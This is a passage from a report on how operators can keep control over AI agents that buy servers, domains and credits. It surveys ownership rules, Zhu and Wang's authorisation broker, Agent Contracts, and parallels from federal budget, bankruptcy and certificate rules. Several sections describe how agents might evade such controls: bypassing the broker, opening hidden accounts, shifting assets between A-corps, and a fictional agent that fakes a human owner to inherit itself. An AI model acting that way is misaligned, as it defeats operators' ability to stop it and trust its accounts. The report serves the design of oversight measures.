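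The rule that binds an operator to its agent's purchase can also help the operator take control of the account. If the purchase was legally the operator's, the operator is the provider's customer and has a good argument for being allowed to close the account. It would need evidence, such as card statements and records showing that the agent was working for it. The provider has reason to be careful, because a thief might make the same claim, so the operator could owe money under a contract while waiting weeks for access to the service it bought.

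An operator that stops an agent should also tell the providers in writing that the agent no longer acts for it. If the agent then places another order with a saved card, the provider will struggle to claim it thought the operator expected the order.

### Should an agent have a company of its own?

The rules so far keep everything in the operator's name, but Arbel and colleagues propose AI-run companies, called A-corps, that could own property and computing power, make contracts and go to court in their own names. Each A-corp would need identifiable human owners. Software cannot simply be put in charge of an ordinary company, since Delaware, for example, requires directors to be natural persons.

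They argue that A-corps would make AI agents accountable. Every action of an A-corp would have to carry a digital certificate identifying the company, and an action without one would not legally count as the company's. Before selling a year of server time, a provider could check the certificate, which is better evidence of authority than an email address. Anyone harmed by the agent would know whom to sue and could collect from the company's assets. The AI systems in charge would have a reason to behave lawfully, because fines and damages would use up resources they need.

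This last argument applies to the many cases in which an agent's human operator could not have foreseen or prevented what the agent did. Punishing the operator then does little to improve the agent's behaviour. An agent whose own company could lose its server might take more care, if it responds to incentives as Arbel and colleagues expect.

However, the arrangement has a serious drawback for an operator that wants to be able to withdraw funding. The A-corp would own the prepaid server and keep it even if the operator cancelled its card. In Arbel and colleagues' proposal, the human owner grants the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other AI systems. The owner could stop the agent only if it could withdraw the certificate, cancel those permissions and take over the company's accounts.

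An agent might also transfer assets before the owner acts. Arbel and colleagues give the example of twins who care about each other's success. One twin could give her property to the other to keep it from being seized. Two A-corps with the same goals could do the same with a server.

An A-corp may make sense for a business meant to run for years whose owners accept that they cannot stop it overnight. For a 30-day task, the operator can keep the account in its own name and use a login system such as WorkOS's, which records the agent and its user separately. This provides much of the traceability without giving the agent property.

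### Balances that belong to a key

Some services could do without named accounts. The agent would pay from a digital wallet, without providing an email address or identity document, and whoever held the wallet's secret key would own the balance.

Papper points out that agents often give up when a website asks them to log in, add a card and create an API key, so they rarely compare many services. If agents could make small payments from a wallet without opening an account, they could try dozens of services for a few cents each. Thieves would have no password reset to exploit, and there would be less personal data to leak. Paying per use also leaves no prepaid term to run.

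An operator may struggle to get its money back from such a wallet. Qu and colleagues note that whoever holds the key controls the wallet, with no need for a verified identity, and that nobody can disable the wallet at the level of the payment network. If the operator and the agent both have the key, either can move the money, and whichever acts first gets it. If a service credits a prepaid balance to the wallet, an operator without the key may have no evidence that it owns the balance.

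In some systems, an operator may never have this option. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes hardware in which an agent creates its own keys and seals them so that even the person who launched it cannot extract them. The paper is a work of speculative design about agents whose owners die. In its scenario, a rule dated 2035 requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir. One agent eventually hires people to pass the identity checks for it, sets up a fake owner and inherits itself. This fictional scenario is not evidence of what agents do, but it identifies a real weakness. If owning a wallet means only holding a key, nothing in the payment system reveals that the human owner has gone.

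Qu and colleagues observe that an agent that depends on a particular host stops when the host shuts it down, however much money is in its wallet. They also describe a shared wallet from which the developer can withdraw the funds. An operator can preserve most of the convenience by keeping the main wallet and giving the agent a small allowance, such as $10, that the operator can afford to lose.

### Ownership rules and what they cost

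| Rule | What it gives the operator | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Open accounts in the operator's name, with an email address that several trusted people can reach | The right to close or recover the account | Somebody has to set up each new provider, which delays the agent |
| Give the agent a limited, short-lived key and keep the owner's login elsewhere | Access that ends soon after the operator stops renewing it | The agent's work stops if renewal fails |
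| Forbid the agent's role to buy long terms or register domains | No long purchases from inside the account | Upkeep of the rules, and requests for exceptions |
| Buy long terms centrally and lend them by the day | The discount, with at most a day left when funding stops | Idle servers if too few agents use them, and a lending system to run |
| Register domains to the company and lend agents subdomains | Control of the name after the task ends | A shared reputation and legal responsibility for its use |
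| Keep the main wallet key and give the agent a small allowance | A small loss if the agent keeps the balance | More frequent top-ups |

A small operator with one agent probably needs only its own email address, a separate login for the owner and a ban on long-term purchases. Central buying pays off only for operators with enough agents to keep the servers busy.

None of these rules helps with an account that the operator does not know about. An agent might open one with a free mailbox, pay from a wallet or choose a free plan that never appears on a card statement. Stripe's tool can list the projects and providers connected to a Stripe account, but not what the agent opened elsewhere. No central register of accounts exists, and a provider will not normally tell a stranger whether an agent is its customer.

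The operator can look for traces of unknown accounts in card statements, the agent's mailbox and records of the websites the agent visited. It can also restrict the agent's internet connection to approved providers from the start, which would prevent many unknown accounts but make the agent less useful for research and shopping. This restriction works only while the agent runs on a computer the operator controls, because a program on a server the operator doesn't know about can open more accounts from there.

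## A formal model for checking purchased resources before use

An operator can own an account without knowing what its agent's purchases can do. An agent may order the right server at the right price and receive a machine with far more power than its task needs. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose a check between delivery and first use. Both work at Accentrust, a Vancouver company, and have university affiliations, Zhu at Georgia Tech and Wang at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

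The model treats payment for a resource and permission to use it as separate, so an agent can lose permission to use a server that is still paid for.

### Two servers with the same receipt

Suppose an agent may spend $20 on an isolated server that can only read data. It orders one, and the price, the order and the delivery receipt are all correct. But the server comes with an administrator's credential that also allows actions over the internet. The purchase passes every check because none of them covers what the server can do.

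Zhu and Wang prove that purchase records alone cannot solve this, however carefully they are handled. Two deliveries could have identical records, *z*, even though one is a read-only server, which the operator's rules allow, and the other is a server with administrator powers, which they forbid. A program that checks only *z* must give the same answer, *f*(*z*), for both, so it either accepts the forbidden server or rejects the allowed one.

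The program has to inspect what the provider delivered to get both cases right, unless there is a reliable upper limit on what the product can do. If the provider guarantees that the $20 server never comes with more than read access, the forbidden delivery cannot happen and the records are enough.

Ordinary cloud servers can also come with permissions that the receipt would not show. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts*, a virtual machine created through Google's console or command-line tool gets a default identity unless the customer chooses otherwise. Depending on the organisation's policy, that identity may automatically have the broad Editor role on the customer's project.

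In another of Zhu and Wang's cases, an agent signs up under four names for four free workers, although its operator allows only one. Checking the price or enforcing a budget wouldn't reveal this violation either, because the agent has spent nothing.

Their third case is a refund that returns the money but leaves the credential working. This frees budget for another purchase, and the agent ends up with two working credentials where the operator allowed one. Real sellers also treat refunds and access separately. Google's interface for developers who sell through its Play store makes ending the buyer's access an optional part of a refund. An older Google command refunded a subscription but left it valid until it expired and let it continue to renew.

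### From order to use in six steps

Zhu and Wang put a program called a broker between the agent and its providers. The operator gives the agent a grant, a signed statement of what it may acquire, for which task and for how long. An AP2 mandate covers a purchase, whereas a grant also covers what the agent does with the thing it bought. Each purchase then goes through six steps:

1. **Propose.** The agent asks for a resource, and the broker compares the request and the expected result with the grant.
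2. **Reserve.** The broker sets aside the money or quota that the purchase needs.
3. **Dispatch.** The broker sends the order to the provider, with an identifier that stays the same if it has to try again.
4. **Quarantine.** Whatever the provider returns, including any key, goes into a store that the agent cannot read.
5. **Resolve.** The broker asks the provider what the resource can actually do. If a necessary fact is missing and has no known upper limit, the process stops here.
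6. **Activate.** The broker compares the resource's real powers with the grant. If they fit, the agent receives a handle, a reference that works only through the broker.

The quarantine also applies to late deliveries. A provider that doesn't respond to an order may have created the server anyway, so the broker treats the outcome as unknown. If the server appears later, it goes into quarantine like any other.

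At activation, the broker checks the new resource together with everything the agent already has. For example, an operator might let an agent read confidential data or publish on the internet, but not both, so the broker could refuse a combination of two purchases that would each be acceptable alone. The agent cannot reset such limits by getting a second grant from the same operator, because the broker counts resources across all of that operator's grants to the agent.

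An agent holding the handle still needs a separate permit for each protected action. The broker checks the resource and the grant before issuing the permit, and checks again when the action takes place. If the operator withdraws the grant between the two checks, the action fails.

### A year of server time under a 30-day grant

Each resource has a validity interval, and so does the grant. The agent can use the resource only while both are current. If the grant ends on day *g*, the resource's own validity ends on day *r* and the operator revokes the grant on day *v*, access ends on

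min(*g*, *r*, *v*)

In the server example, the grant ends on day 30 and the paid year ends on day 365. Without a revocation, the agent loses access on day 30, and the operator has 335 days of server time left to use for something else or give up.

Cancelling the card on day 3 would not change when access ends, because it does not revoke the grant. To end access on day 3, the operator also has to revoke the grant that day. The same limit applies to anything the agent builds on the server. For example, if the agent uses the server to set up a helper agent with its own handle, that handle stops working when the server stops working or the grant ends.

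A resource's powers must not exceed an upper limit derived from the grant, and its period of validity counts as one of those powers. If the limit is 30 days and the provider reports that a server is valid for a year, a strict broker refuses to activate it. To give the agent 30 days on that server, whoever sets up the broker would have to describe the shortened access that the broker offers, rather than the server's full term.

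A refusal at activation also comes after the money is spent. If the agent openly asks for a year, the broker can refuse at the proposal step and save the $360. But if the agent asks for a month and the provider delivers a year, the broker finds out only after the order is complete. The model protects the operator's control better than the operator's budget, so it works best alongside a limit on contract length applied at payment.

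When the grant ends, the agent can no longer redirect the domain or spend the API credits, but programs already running on the server can continue, just as they do when an operator only changes the keys. Zhu and Wang suggest several points at which to check a cloud machine, including when it starts, when it connects to a network and when its programs take protected actions. If the only check were at the start, a program launched on day 29 would still be running on day 31. The operator needs the broker either to shut the machine down when the grant ends or to route all the machine's traffic through a gateway that stops forwarding it at that point. Even without either measure, the program would lose access to the paid language model if the broker held the API key.

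### What the proofs cover

Zhu and Wang describe the system as a set of 16 permitted steps, such as issuing a grant, activating a resource or recording a refund. They then define six safety rules. The system starts with no grants or resources, so all six rules hold at the start. They show that if the rules hold before a permitted step, they also hold after it, so no sequence of permitted steps, however long, can break them.

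From this they derive eight results. Several bear directly on prepaid services:

- Paying for a resource or receiving it does not make it usable.
- Every usable resource traces back to a grant that is still current.
- Splitting an order into smaller ones does not get around a limit on the total.
- A refund does not free up a place for another resource. The old one counts until the operator cuts off access to it or has proof that nobody can use it.
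- After the operator changes the rules or revokes a grant, old permits stop working.

The proofs also show that if the broker crashes halfway through an activation and restarts, the agent cannot end up with two active copies of the same purchase. These results depend on 11 assumptions about the broker, the providers and the surrounding software. A real system gets the guarantees only if it meets the assumptions and its code follows the model.

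### Tests without real providers

Zhu and Wang wrote a reference program and ran it on 60 traces, which are scripted records of a purchase and its use. The traces covered five kinds of resource: paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and child agents. The program accepted all 20 benign traces and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, 25 at activation, five during delivery and ten at use. A separately written checker gave the same results on all 60 and rejected 89 further records that had been tampered with.

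Six simpler checks, including one that used only the price, accepted every trace, safe or unsafe, because Zhu and Wang constructed the traces so that everything those checks examined was in order. The comparison therefore illustrates the argument about identical receipts, but doesn't measure how often real payment systems let in dangerous resources.

The traces involved no real payments, online accounts or cloud servers. They show that a program can apply the rules consistently to the situations its designers thought of. They reveal little about real providers, because the designers also wrote the provider's answers. If a cloud company's description of a server omitted one of the server's permissions, the broker might activate a server it should have refused, and no trace of this kind would expose the mistake.

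A second trial used more real software. It took parts of two command-line agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and ran nine cases with each. Their requests led to the creation of containers, which are isolated packages for running programs, on a local computer with the network turned off. The results of the 18 cases were:

| Cases | What happened | Containers created | Authorised starts |
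|---|---|---|---|
| 2 benign | Completed normally | 2 | 2 |
| 6 unsafe | Refused before a container existed, for example because the request had been altered | 0 | 0 |
| 8 unsafe | Refused before the container started, for example because its settings had changed since inspection | 8 | 0 |
| 2 unsafe | First start allowed, attempt to reuse the permission refused | 2 | 2 |

None of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised request to start a container. But no language model chose the requests, and no cloud company took part. The trial also did not test whether the broker could cut off a container that was already running, which has to happen when a 30-day grant ends.

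The checks are fast. A complete trace took a median of about two milliseconds on an Apple M4 Max, not counting storage, network delays or the provider's response. Waiting for a provider to describe its server would probably take much longer than deciding whether to activate it.

### Which facts the broker would need

Zhu and Wang list 39 pieces of information that activation requires, such as who controls the resource, how long it is valid and whether the agent can pass it on. They looked for each one in 32 items of public documentation from the AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests and the protocols AP2, UCP, A2A (for communication between agents) and MCP (for connecting agents to tools).

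That makes 1,248 item-field pairs. In 1,230 of them (98.6%), the item did not supply the information in a form the broker could rely on. No item supplied all 39 fields.

The percentage makes the task look harder than it is. In a separate analysis of AP2, Zhu and Wang found that the operator's own system would work out 18 of the 39 fields, such as what the agent already holds. No payment protocol could be expected to supply those. Another eight came from the payment records, which left 13 for the provider. The obstacle is getting those 13, though the large cloud companies' inspection tools, which the audit did not cover, may already provide some of them.

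### An agent that goes around the broker

The guarantees require every purchase, delivery and protected use to pass through the broker, and the agent must never hold the raw key. These conditions are hard for a general-purpose agent to meet. The versions for Codex and Gemini CLI exclude ordinary shell commands and direct network access from the guarantee, yet coding agents rely heavily on both. An agent with a web browser and a payment card could rent a server from a company unknown to the broker, and the broker could not quarantine it.

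Sign-up systems for agents would need changes too. With Stripe Projects, the agent can use the key that the provider returns, and Kernel gives the agent its tokens directly. The broker would have to receive those keys and tokens instead and pass on each request. Zhu and Wang exclude any provider whose service cannot work this way, so an operator who wants the full guarantee may have fewer providers to choose from.

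The limits on numbers have a similar weakness. To count an agent's four free workers as four, the broker must recognise that all four names belong to the same agent. If it can't tell who is behind an account, it is supposed to refuse it, but it can't refuse an account it never sees, such as one the agent opened with its own mailbox.

Keys that expire quickly would reduce the damage from a leak. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) suggest giving agents extra permissions for short periods and making every new credential expire no later than those permissions do. In their example, an agent could have read permission for at most 60 minutes and write permission for at most 20. A copied key would then stop working within an hour, even if the server it gives access to was paid for until the end of the year.

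Parkinson and colleagues, much like Zhu and Wang, assume that every route by which the agent can act passes through the system that issues its credentials. They call this their most demanding assumption. A tool may have its own credentials that the issuer doesn't know about. An agent with administrator rights might also do lasting harm within an hour by creating a permanent key. Their design is a proposal with a simulated example, and they leave open how well it would work in practice.

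Strict checks can also hinder legitimate work. Zhu and Wang's earlier paper, *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), used real language models to test a related system that compared each action with the user's request. None of the 198 trials with unsafe requests ended in a completed unsafe action, though 40 got as far as an accepted draft. But by the strictest measure, none of the 108 legitimate trials finished either, and only 36 produced any output under the system's controls. The newer model's perfect score on 20 benign traces does not show whether it would do better, because no language model made decisions in those traces.

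### Agent Contracts: limits on the task

Another approach sets limits on the agent's task instead of its purchases. Independent researchers Ye and Tan (2026) wrote *Agent Contracts* in response to cases like one in late 2025, when two agents got stuck asking each other for clarification for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 API bill.

The contract is a machine-readable task description, not a legal agreement. It has seven parts: the input, the required output, the permitted tools, resource limits, a time limit, success criteria and stopping conditions. An agent may divide its task among other agents, but their combined budgets cannot exceed its own. The contract ends when the task succeeds, breaks a limit, runs out of time or is cancelled.

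In a test on 70 programming problems, agents with contracts used 90% fewer tokens (the units of text that language models process) than agents without them. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for the other agents, a difference that was not statistically significant. The contracts also allowed three rounds of revision instead of six, so the token budget alone does not explain the saving.

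In another test, teams of three agents worked on 50 research topics. The budgets handed out never exceeded the total, but one agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the system stopped it. Ye and Tan explain that a request's token count is known only after the language model finishes it, so a monitor can block the next request but not the one that breaks the limit. A monitor that counted purchases this way would record a year of server time only after the agent had paid for it. The problem is easier to fix for purchases than for tokens, because the price is known before the agent pays.

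A contract with a $600 budget and a 30-day limit would still allow the agent's original purchases, which cost $580 on day 1. The agent would have to stop on day 30, but the server would still be paid for, and a program the agent left on it could keep running. The operator could avoid this by leaving payment tools out of the contract, if the agent can do the task without them.

The two frameworks could be combined by using the contract's time limit as the end date of the grant. On their own, they would treat the $360 server differently from each other and from a limit on contract length:

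| Control | When the agent orders the year on day 1 | After day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Contracts with $600 and 30 days | Allowed | The agent stops, but the server and its programs can continue |
| Zhu and Wang's model with a 30-day grant | Refused, or activated with access shortened to 30 days | If activated, the agent's handle no longer works, and the operator keeps the rest of the year |
| 31-day limit on contract length | Refused before payment | No server time remains |

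## Lessons from rules for people who spend expiring funds

Most of the limits on agents described so far are proposals or prototypes. Governments, courts and standards bodies have been limiting purchases by people whose money or authority will run out for much longer. Their rules block many long commitments, but the exceptions are large, and buyers sometimes pay a lot for the protection.

### Money that expires on 30 September

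Congress gives US federal agencies money for a single fiscal year, ending on 30 September, unless it provides otherwise. An agency can make new commitments with the money only during that year. It then has five more years to pay for commitments already made, according to *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2004), a legal handbook from Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office. Cancelling an agent's card similarly stops new commitments but not those already made. An agency could stretch its money by signing long contracts on the last day of the fiscal year, but two old rules limit what it can gain.

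The bona fide needs rule requires an agency to spend a year's money on that year's genuine needs. Under Title 31 of the U.S. Code, money for a fixed period can pay only for expenses "properly incurred" in that period or contracts "properly made" within it. GAO's example of a violation is an agency that buys a truckload of pencils in September when it already has enough for several years. In a 1921 case, an agency broke the rule by ordering gasoline three days before the fiscal year ended, for delivery in monthly instalments during the next one. A National Park Service plan to pay a full year's rent on 1 May also broke the rule, because the last seven months of the lease belonged to the following fiscal year.

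For services, GAO suggests asking what the agency would have if the contract stopped halfway. Half a window-cleaning contract leaves half the windows clean, so each year's money should pay for that year's cleaning. Half a research study is worth very little, so the agency can charge the whole study to the year it signed the contract. Renting a server is more like window cleaning, because a rental that stops halfway has still provided half the computing time.

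Congress has since loosened the rule for such services. Most agencies can now sign a one-year contract at any time in the fiscal year and charge all of it to that year's money. A contract that starts on 30 September can have 364 of its 365 days in the next fiscal year. The agency still needs a genuine reason for the contract, but the date no longer rules out a term of the same length as the one for the agent's $360 server.

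The second rule bans paying in advance. *Title 31* of the U.S. Code limits a payment to the value of services already provided or goods already delivered. A company renting a server to an agency for $360 a year could collect $30 after each month, but not the full $360 on the first day.

Because this ban does not limit the length of the contract and the bona fide needs rule does not limit when the agency pays, an operator needs both kinds of protection. The length condition proposed for payment mandates therefore covers both the last day of service and the last day the customer could owe something.

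### Who decides what an agency needs

The agency itself first judges whether a purchase meets a genuine need. Its inspector general can question the purchase, and GAO can issue a legal decision, usually long after the money has been spent.

GAO's *Architect of the Capitol* (2026) reports that this office, which maintains the buildings of Congress, ordered $4.56 million of emergency supplies on 27 September 2023, three days before its money expired. The order covered 115,000 COVID-19 tests and 100,000 each of two kinds of mask, boxes of gloves and containers of wipes. All of the supplies arrived in the next fiscal year. The office had set a deadline of 28 July for such requests but waived it for this one.

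Somebody complained to the inspector general that same month. GAO ruled in April 2026, about two and a half years after the purchase, that the order was legal. Agencies may buy stock for later use if the quantity and delivery time are reasonable, and the office had allowed about four tests for each of 30,000 people. GAO judged the need as of the day of the order. By August 2024, the month the inspector general gave as the tests' expiry date, the office had handed out 27% of the tests and less than 4% of any other item. This did not make the purchase improper, because emergency supplies can be worth having even if no emergency occurs.

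An agent could defend a year of server time in much the same way, by arguing that the task might overrun, that servers might become scarce, and that spare capacity is prudent. It would also be writing the justification for its own purchase. A reviewer could be stricter than GAO, but any test based on need must allow for some plausible emergencies, and a ruling that took as long as this one would come after the server time had expired.

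To commit expiring money, an agency needs a binding agreement for specific goods or services. In September 2004 the Defense Department ordered "equipment through the Pentagon IT Store", and GAO found that the order committed no money until the department described the equipment in the next fiscal year. An order for Xerox 3400 printers was specific enough to count. The requirement keeps agencies from parking money in vague orders. An agent can also park money by buying prepaid credits, since it can decide later what to use them for.

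### Cloud discounts that agencies cannot easily buy

These rules make it hard for agencies to buy the long-term cloud discounts that private companies use. In GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026), officials at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, say complex procurement requirements keep agencies from using reserved instances and savings plans. They expect agencies to spend about $7 billion on rented computing infrastructure between 2023 and 2028. Better cost management and full use of savings plans could save over $2.35 billion, about a third of that spending.

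The estimate is a forecast, and some of the savings would come from measures that no rule prevents, such as turning off idle machines. Still, it suggests that a strict limit on commitments can be expensive for a customer that will certainly need servers next year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did manage to use reserved instances, which, together with measures such as scheduling when its machines run, cut its annual costs by about 40%.

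Other agencies buy cloud services through resellers. In FedScoop's *Congress can make a quick and easy procurement fix to save millions*, procurement consultant Michael Garland explains that resellers commit to a cloud provider for several years and sell the service to the government one year at a time. The reseller keeps some or all of the discount for the long commitment as payment for the risk that the agency will leave after any given year. Garland wants Congress to allow longer commitments. But paying a reseller for the right to leave may be a good deal for an operator that wants to be able to stop its agent.

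GSA's lawyers once read the ban on advance payment so strictly that agencies paid 10% to 20% more for online software subscriptions, according to Federal News Network's *Blame the lawyers if your agency is paying 10%-to-25% more* (2023). GSA's senior procurement executive changed the guidance in March 2024. Under Koses (2024), *Guidance on Payment for Software Licenses Delivered via SaaS*, paying upfront for a subscription does not count as paying in advance if the agency gets immediate and continuous access, the price and term are fixed, and the cost does not depend on use.

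The new reading treats the licence as something the seller delivers on day 1, even though the agency will use it for a year. GAO's *Authority to Make Advance Payments for Technical Support* (1995) applied an older exception for publications to a technical database on CD-ROM. Both are sensible enough for a government office. But if a limit for agents depended on the delivery date, a seller could describe a year of server time as a licence delivered today. A limit based on the last day of service avoids this problem.

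Sellers also know when customers have money to use up. AWS's 2022 post *Four ways to buy cloud with federal year-end funds* recommended one-year and three-year Reserved Instances, at discounts of up to 75%, to agencies with budget left before 30 September. It did not explain how an agency could prepay for one without breaking the ban. If AI agents with expiring budgets become common customers, sellers will have reason to make them similar offers.

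The comparison with agents is weakest on enforcement. An agency that wants money next year has to explain its spending to Congress, and its staff have jobs to protect. An agent whose card has been cancelled may have no future funding to lose. However, software can apply the ban on advance payment before an agent pays, since it only needs to compare the payment with what the seller has delivered, though the bona fide needs rule is much harder to automate.

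### The last-week surge

The rules do not stop agencies from spending heavily at the end of the year. Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* that federal procurement in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of it. That puts about 9% of the year's total into the last week, compared with 1.9% if spending were even. They used records of nearly all federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion according to Chicago Policy Review's *Expiring Budgets and Spending Sprees*.

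Their explanation is that an agency holds money back because it doesn't know what it will need later in the year. If no emergency comes, it has to spend the reserve quickly or lose it, so it accepts projects it would have turned down months earlier.

Liebman and Mahoney tested whether late purchases are worse by using quality ratings for $130 billion of information technology projects. In the 2013 version of the study, projects from the last week of the fiscal year were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to have a quality score below the central value. One agency could carry unused technology money into the next year, and its technology spending showed neither a surge in the last week nor a drop in quality. Liebman and Mahoney fitted a model to the data and estimated that carry-over could raise the benefit from spending by up to 13%, and that partial carry-over would achieve much of this gain.

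The evidence for carry-over is weaker than the evidence for the surge because it comes from a single agency, which may differ from the others in many ways. GAO studies going back to 1980 consistently found that year-end spending is not inherently more wasteful than spending at other times. Some late spending is seasonal. A firefighting programme, for example, should spend more in the last quarter of the fiscal year because that is the main fire season in many states. GAO saw the surge as a symptom of poor budget management. The low ratings for late technology projects suggest that late timing can do harm, but they don't show that other late purchases, such as fuel or furniture, were bad.

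Congress has sometimes tried to limit the year-end surge in spending with caps. In the 1990 fiscal year, the Defense Department could commit no more than 20% of its money in the last two months, when an even pace would have used 17%. GAO supported such caps as a temporary measure but found them difficult to administer, and warned that they might only move the surge a few months earlier.

A cap on late spending would not have stopped the agent in the example, which bought everything on day 1. Federal agencies know when their money expires, so they can save it until shortly before then. An agent whose operator may cancel its card at any moment has less reason to wait. If expiring budgets affect agents as they affect agencies, an operator should probably look for a surge in spending at the start of a task or just after a warning.

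### Carry-over for an agent

An operator could let an agent keep part of what it saves for its next task. Suppose the agent values a dollar for the next task as much as a dollar now. Let *c* be the share it may carry over and *q* the chance that it will get to use the money. Upgrading the server from a month to a year costs $310, so the upgrade costs the agent

*c* × *q* × $310

in future budget. If the agent keeps half and has an 80% chance of using it, this comes to $124. The agent would then buy the year only if the extra eleven months were worth more than $124 to it. Without carry-over, any possible use for them would be enough.

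The incentive disappears as *q* approaches zero. An agent that expects its operator to cancel the card tomorrow gains nothing from a promise about the next task. Carry-over should therefore discourage ordinary waste, but it may fail when the operator is about to withdraw the money, which is when a long prepaid term matters most. The operator could protect the savings from cancellation, but it would then give up control of part of its own money.

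Carry-over also raises the amount an agent can spend at once. An agent that saves $438 on each of four tasks and keeps the money has an extra $1,752 for the fifth. An operator can avoid this by returning the cash to its own account and counting the saving in the agent's score. That works only if the agent responds to the score, and a future budget may not influence an agent that has no link between tasks. Government offices don't have this problem, since the same office usually continues into the next fiscal year on 1 October.

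### When a trustee takes over

Bankruptcy law covers the period after a spender loses control of its money. In the United States, a trustee may take over the affairs of a bankrupt person or company. The U.S. Code's *Executory contracts and unexpired leases* lets the trustee, with the court's approval, keep or reject contracts that are still running.

This power covers executory contracts, in which both sides still have important duties to perform. The law firm Troutman Pepper's *Creditor's Rights Toolkit* (2023) explains that rejection counts as a breach of the contract, not a termination, so the other side can claim damages. But a bankrupt customer often cannot pay its debts in full, and *Demystification of Contracts in Bankruptcy* notes that the claim may be worth only "pennies on the dollar". The trustee can thus get out of future payments cheaply, which would be valuable for a discounted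 one-year server contract with nothing upfront and $30 a month to pay.

Getting back money already paid is harder. A debtor named Boates, who expected to go bankrupt, paid a law firm $60,000 in advance to defend him in a dispute over one of his debts. The agreement treated the fee as earned on payment. After the bankruptcy began, the trustee tried to reject the agreement and recover the money. The law firm replied that Boates had already done his part by paying.

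In June 2016 an appeal panel sided with the trustee, according to the law firm Severson & Werson. The lawyers had not done any of the work, and Boates still had to cover litigation costs, so both sides had duties left. Midpage's *In re Craighton Thomas Boates* adds that the panel set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back, so the trustee may not have recovered the full $60,000.

The unpaid litigation costs mattered because, if Boates had owed nothing more, the lawyers would have had a stronger argument that the contract was no longer executory. A customer who has prepaid for a server and owes no further charges is in that position. If the customer went bankrupt, the trustee could still take over the server as the customer's property, but might have no contract to reject and no refund to collect. The power to reject contracts would therefore help less when an agent has paid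 more of the price in advance.

Bankruptcy law also sets a default for liquidations, in which a contract normally counts as rejected if the trustee has not adopted it within 60 days. LexBlog reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this default even to a contract that the debtor had not listed and the trustee did not know about. The court also approved an older ruling that trustees have a duty to look for unlisted contracts.

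Operators could copy this default. After stopping an agent, an operator would review its known purchases and, after say seven days, close every account that nobody had chosen to keep. The rule would not cover accounts the operator hasn't found. Even in bankruptcy, rejecting a contract frees the customer from its own duties but doesn't shut off the service, so a forgotten server that was already paid for could presumably keep running.

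The larger difference is that an operator who cancels a card is usually solvent. Courts let a bankruptcy trustee break contracts because there isn't enough money to pay everyone, and the creditors share the loss. That reason doesn't apply to a solvent company that has changed its mind about an agent, so the company needs a cancellation right in the contract or a provider willing to grant one.

### Shorter lives for website certificates

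The rules in the examples so far bind the buyer, but website security certificates have a limit that binds the sellers. A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real holder of a domain name. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and browsers reject those from untrusted issuers. Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum.

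In April 2025 the forum voted to shorten the maximum life of a certificate in three steps. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) lists 25 of 30 issuers in favour and none against. All four major browser makers also voted for the change, according to SSL Insights' *CA/Browser Forum's 47-Day Certificate Roadmap*. The dates below come from PostQuantum's *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025), and the last column follows from them.

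| Certificates issued | Maximum life | Fewest certificates that cover a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 1 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 2 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 4 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 8 |

Issuers must also check more often that the customer still controls the domain. Otherwise, a domain's former holder might still be able to get certificates for it. Issuers could once rely on a check for 398 days, and Wilson (2025), in *Voting Period Begins*, gives the eventual limit as 10 days.

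An earlier proposal, CA/Browser Forum (2019), also supported short lives because some issuers had repeatedly backdated certificates to avoid rules that took effect on a certain date. The shorter the maximum life, the sooner a backdated certificate expires. Any system that relies on sellers to state dates honestly, including a length condition for agents, faces the same risk. Some certificate issuers gave false dates even though they depend on the trust of browser makers.

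The main objection was the extra work. Akamai, which sells internet services, estimates that moving from annual certificates to 47-day ones means nine times as much work. TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained, thought the last step was too drastic. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes its warning that websites unable to automate renewal might give up encrypted connections altogether. Those sites could then become less secure because of a limit meant to improve security.

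The first step took effect on schedule. DigiCert, a large issuer, moved early and has issued certificates for at most 199 days since 24 February 2026. It stays a day below the limit to allow for errors in calculating time. A server company with a 31-day limit might sell 30-day terms for the same reason. SSL Insights, which sells certificates, warns that the 200-day limit already breaks annual renewal routines and that forgotten certificates are the biggest risk. Hicks (2026) advises website owners to list their certificates and automate renewal now, because manual work will not keep up. The change is evidence that sellers can adapt to a shared limit within a year, but it does not yet show how many websites have failed because of the limit or how much misuse it has prevented.

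After the change, issuers can still sell plans that last several years, because the limit applies to each certificate and not to the payment. The customer pays in advance and receives a series of short-lived certificates.

However, a customer with a multi-year plan gets nothing new unless it can still pass the check on its domain. A server provider could use similar terms, charging the annual price in advance for a year of server time but delivering it 30 days at a time, with the operator confirming each renewal. If the operator cancelled on day 3 and confirmed no renewals, the server would stop on day 30. The operator would get the annual discount as long as the project continued, but if the project ended early, it would lose the unused months unless the provider refunded them.

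Renewals would give the operator control only if the provider required confirmation from a key or account that the agent cannot use. Automated certificate checks establish that a program controls a website or its domain settings, but they don't establish that anyone authorised the program to renew. An agent that controls both the server and the domain in the example could pass these checks every 47 days for as long as those services lasted.

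The server market also has no counterpart to the browser makers. Browsers reject certificates that last too long, so website owners gain little from them and issuers have to follow the limit. A server works just as well whether a customer rented it for a month or a year. Card networks could perhaps fill the browsers' role by refusing agents' payments to sellers that leave out the end date, but agents also pay in other ways.
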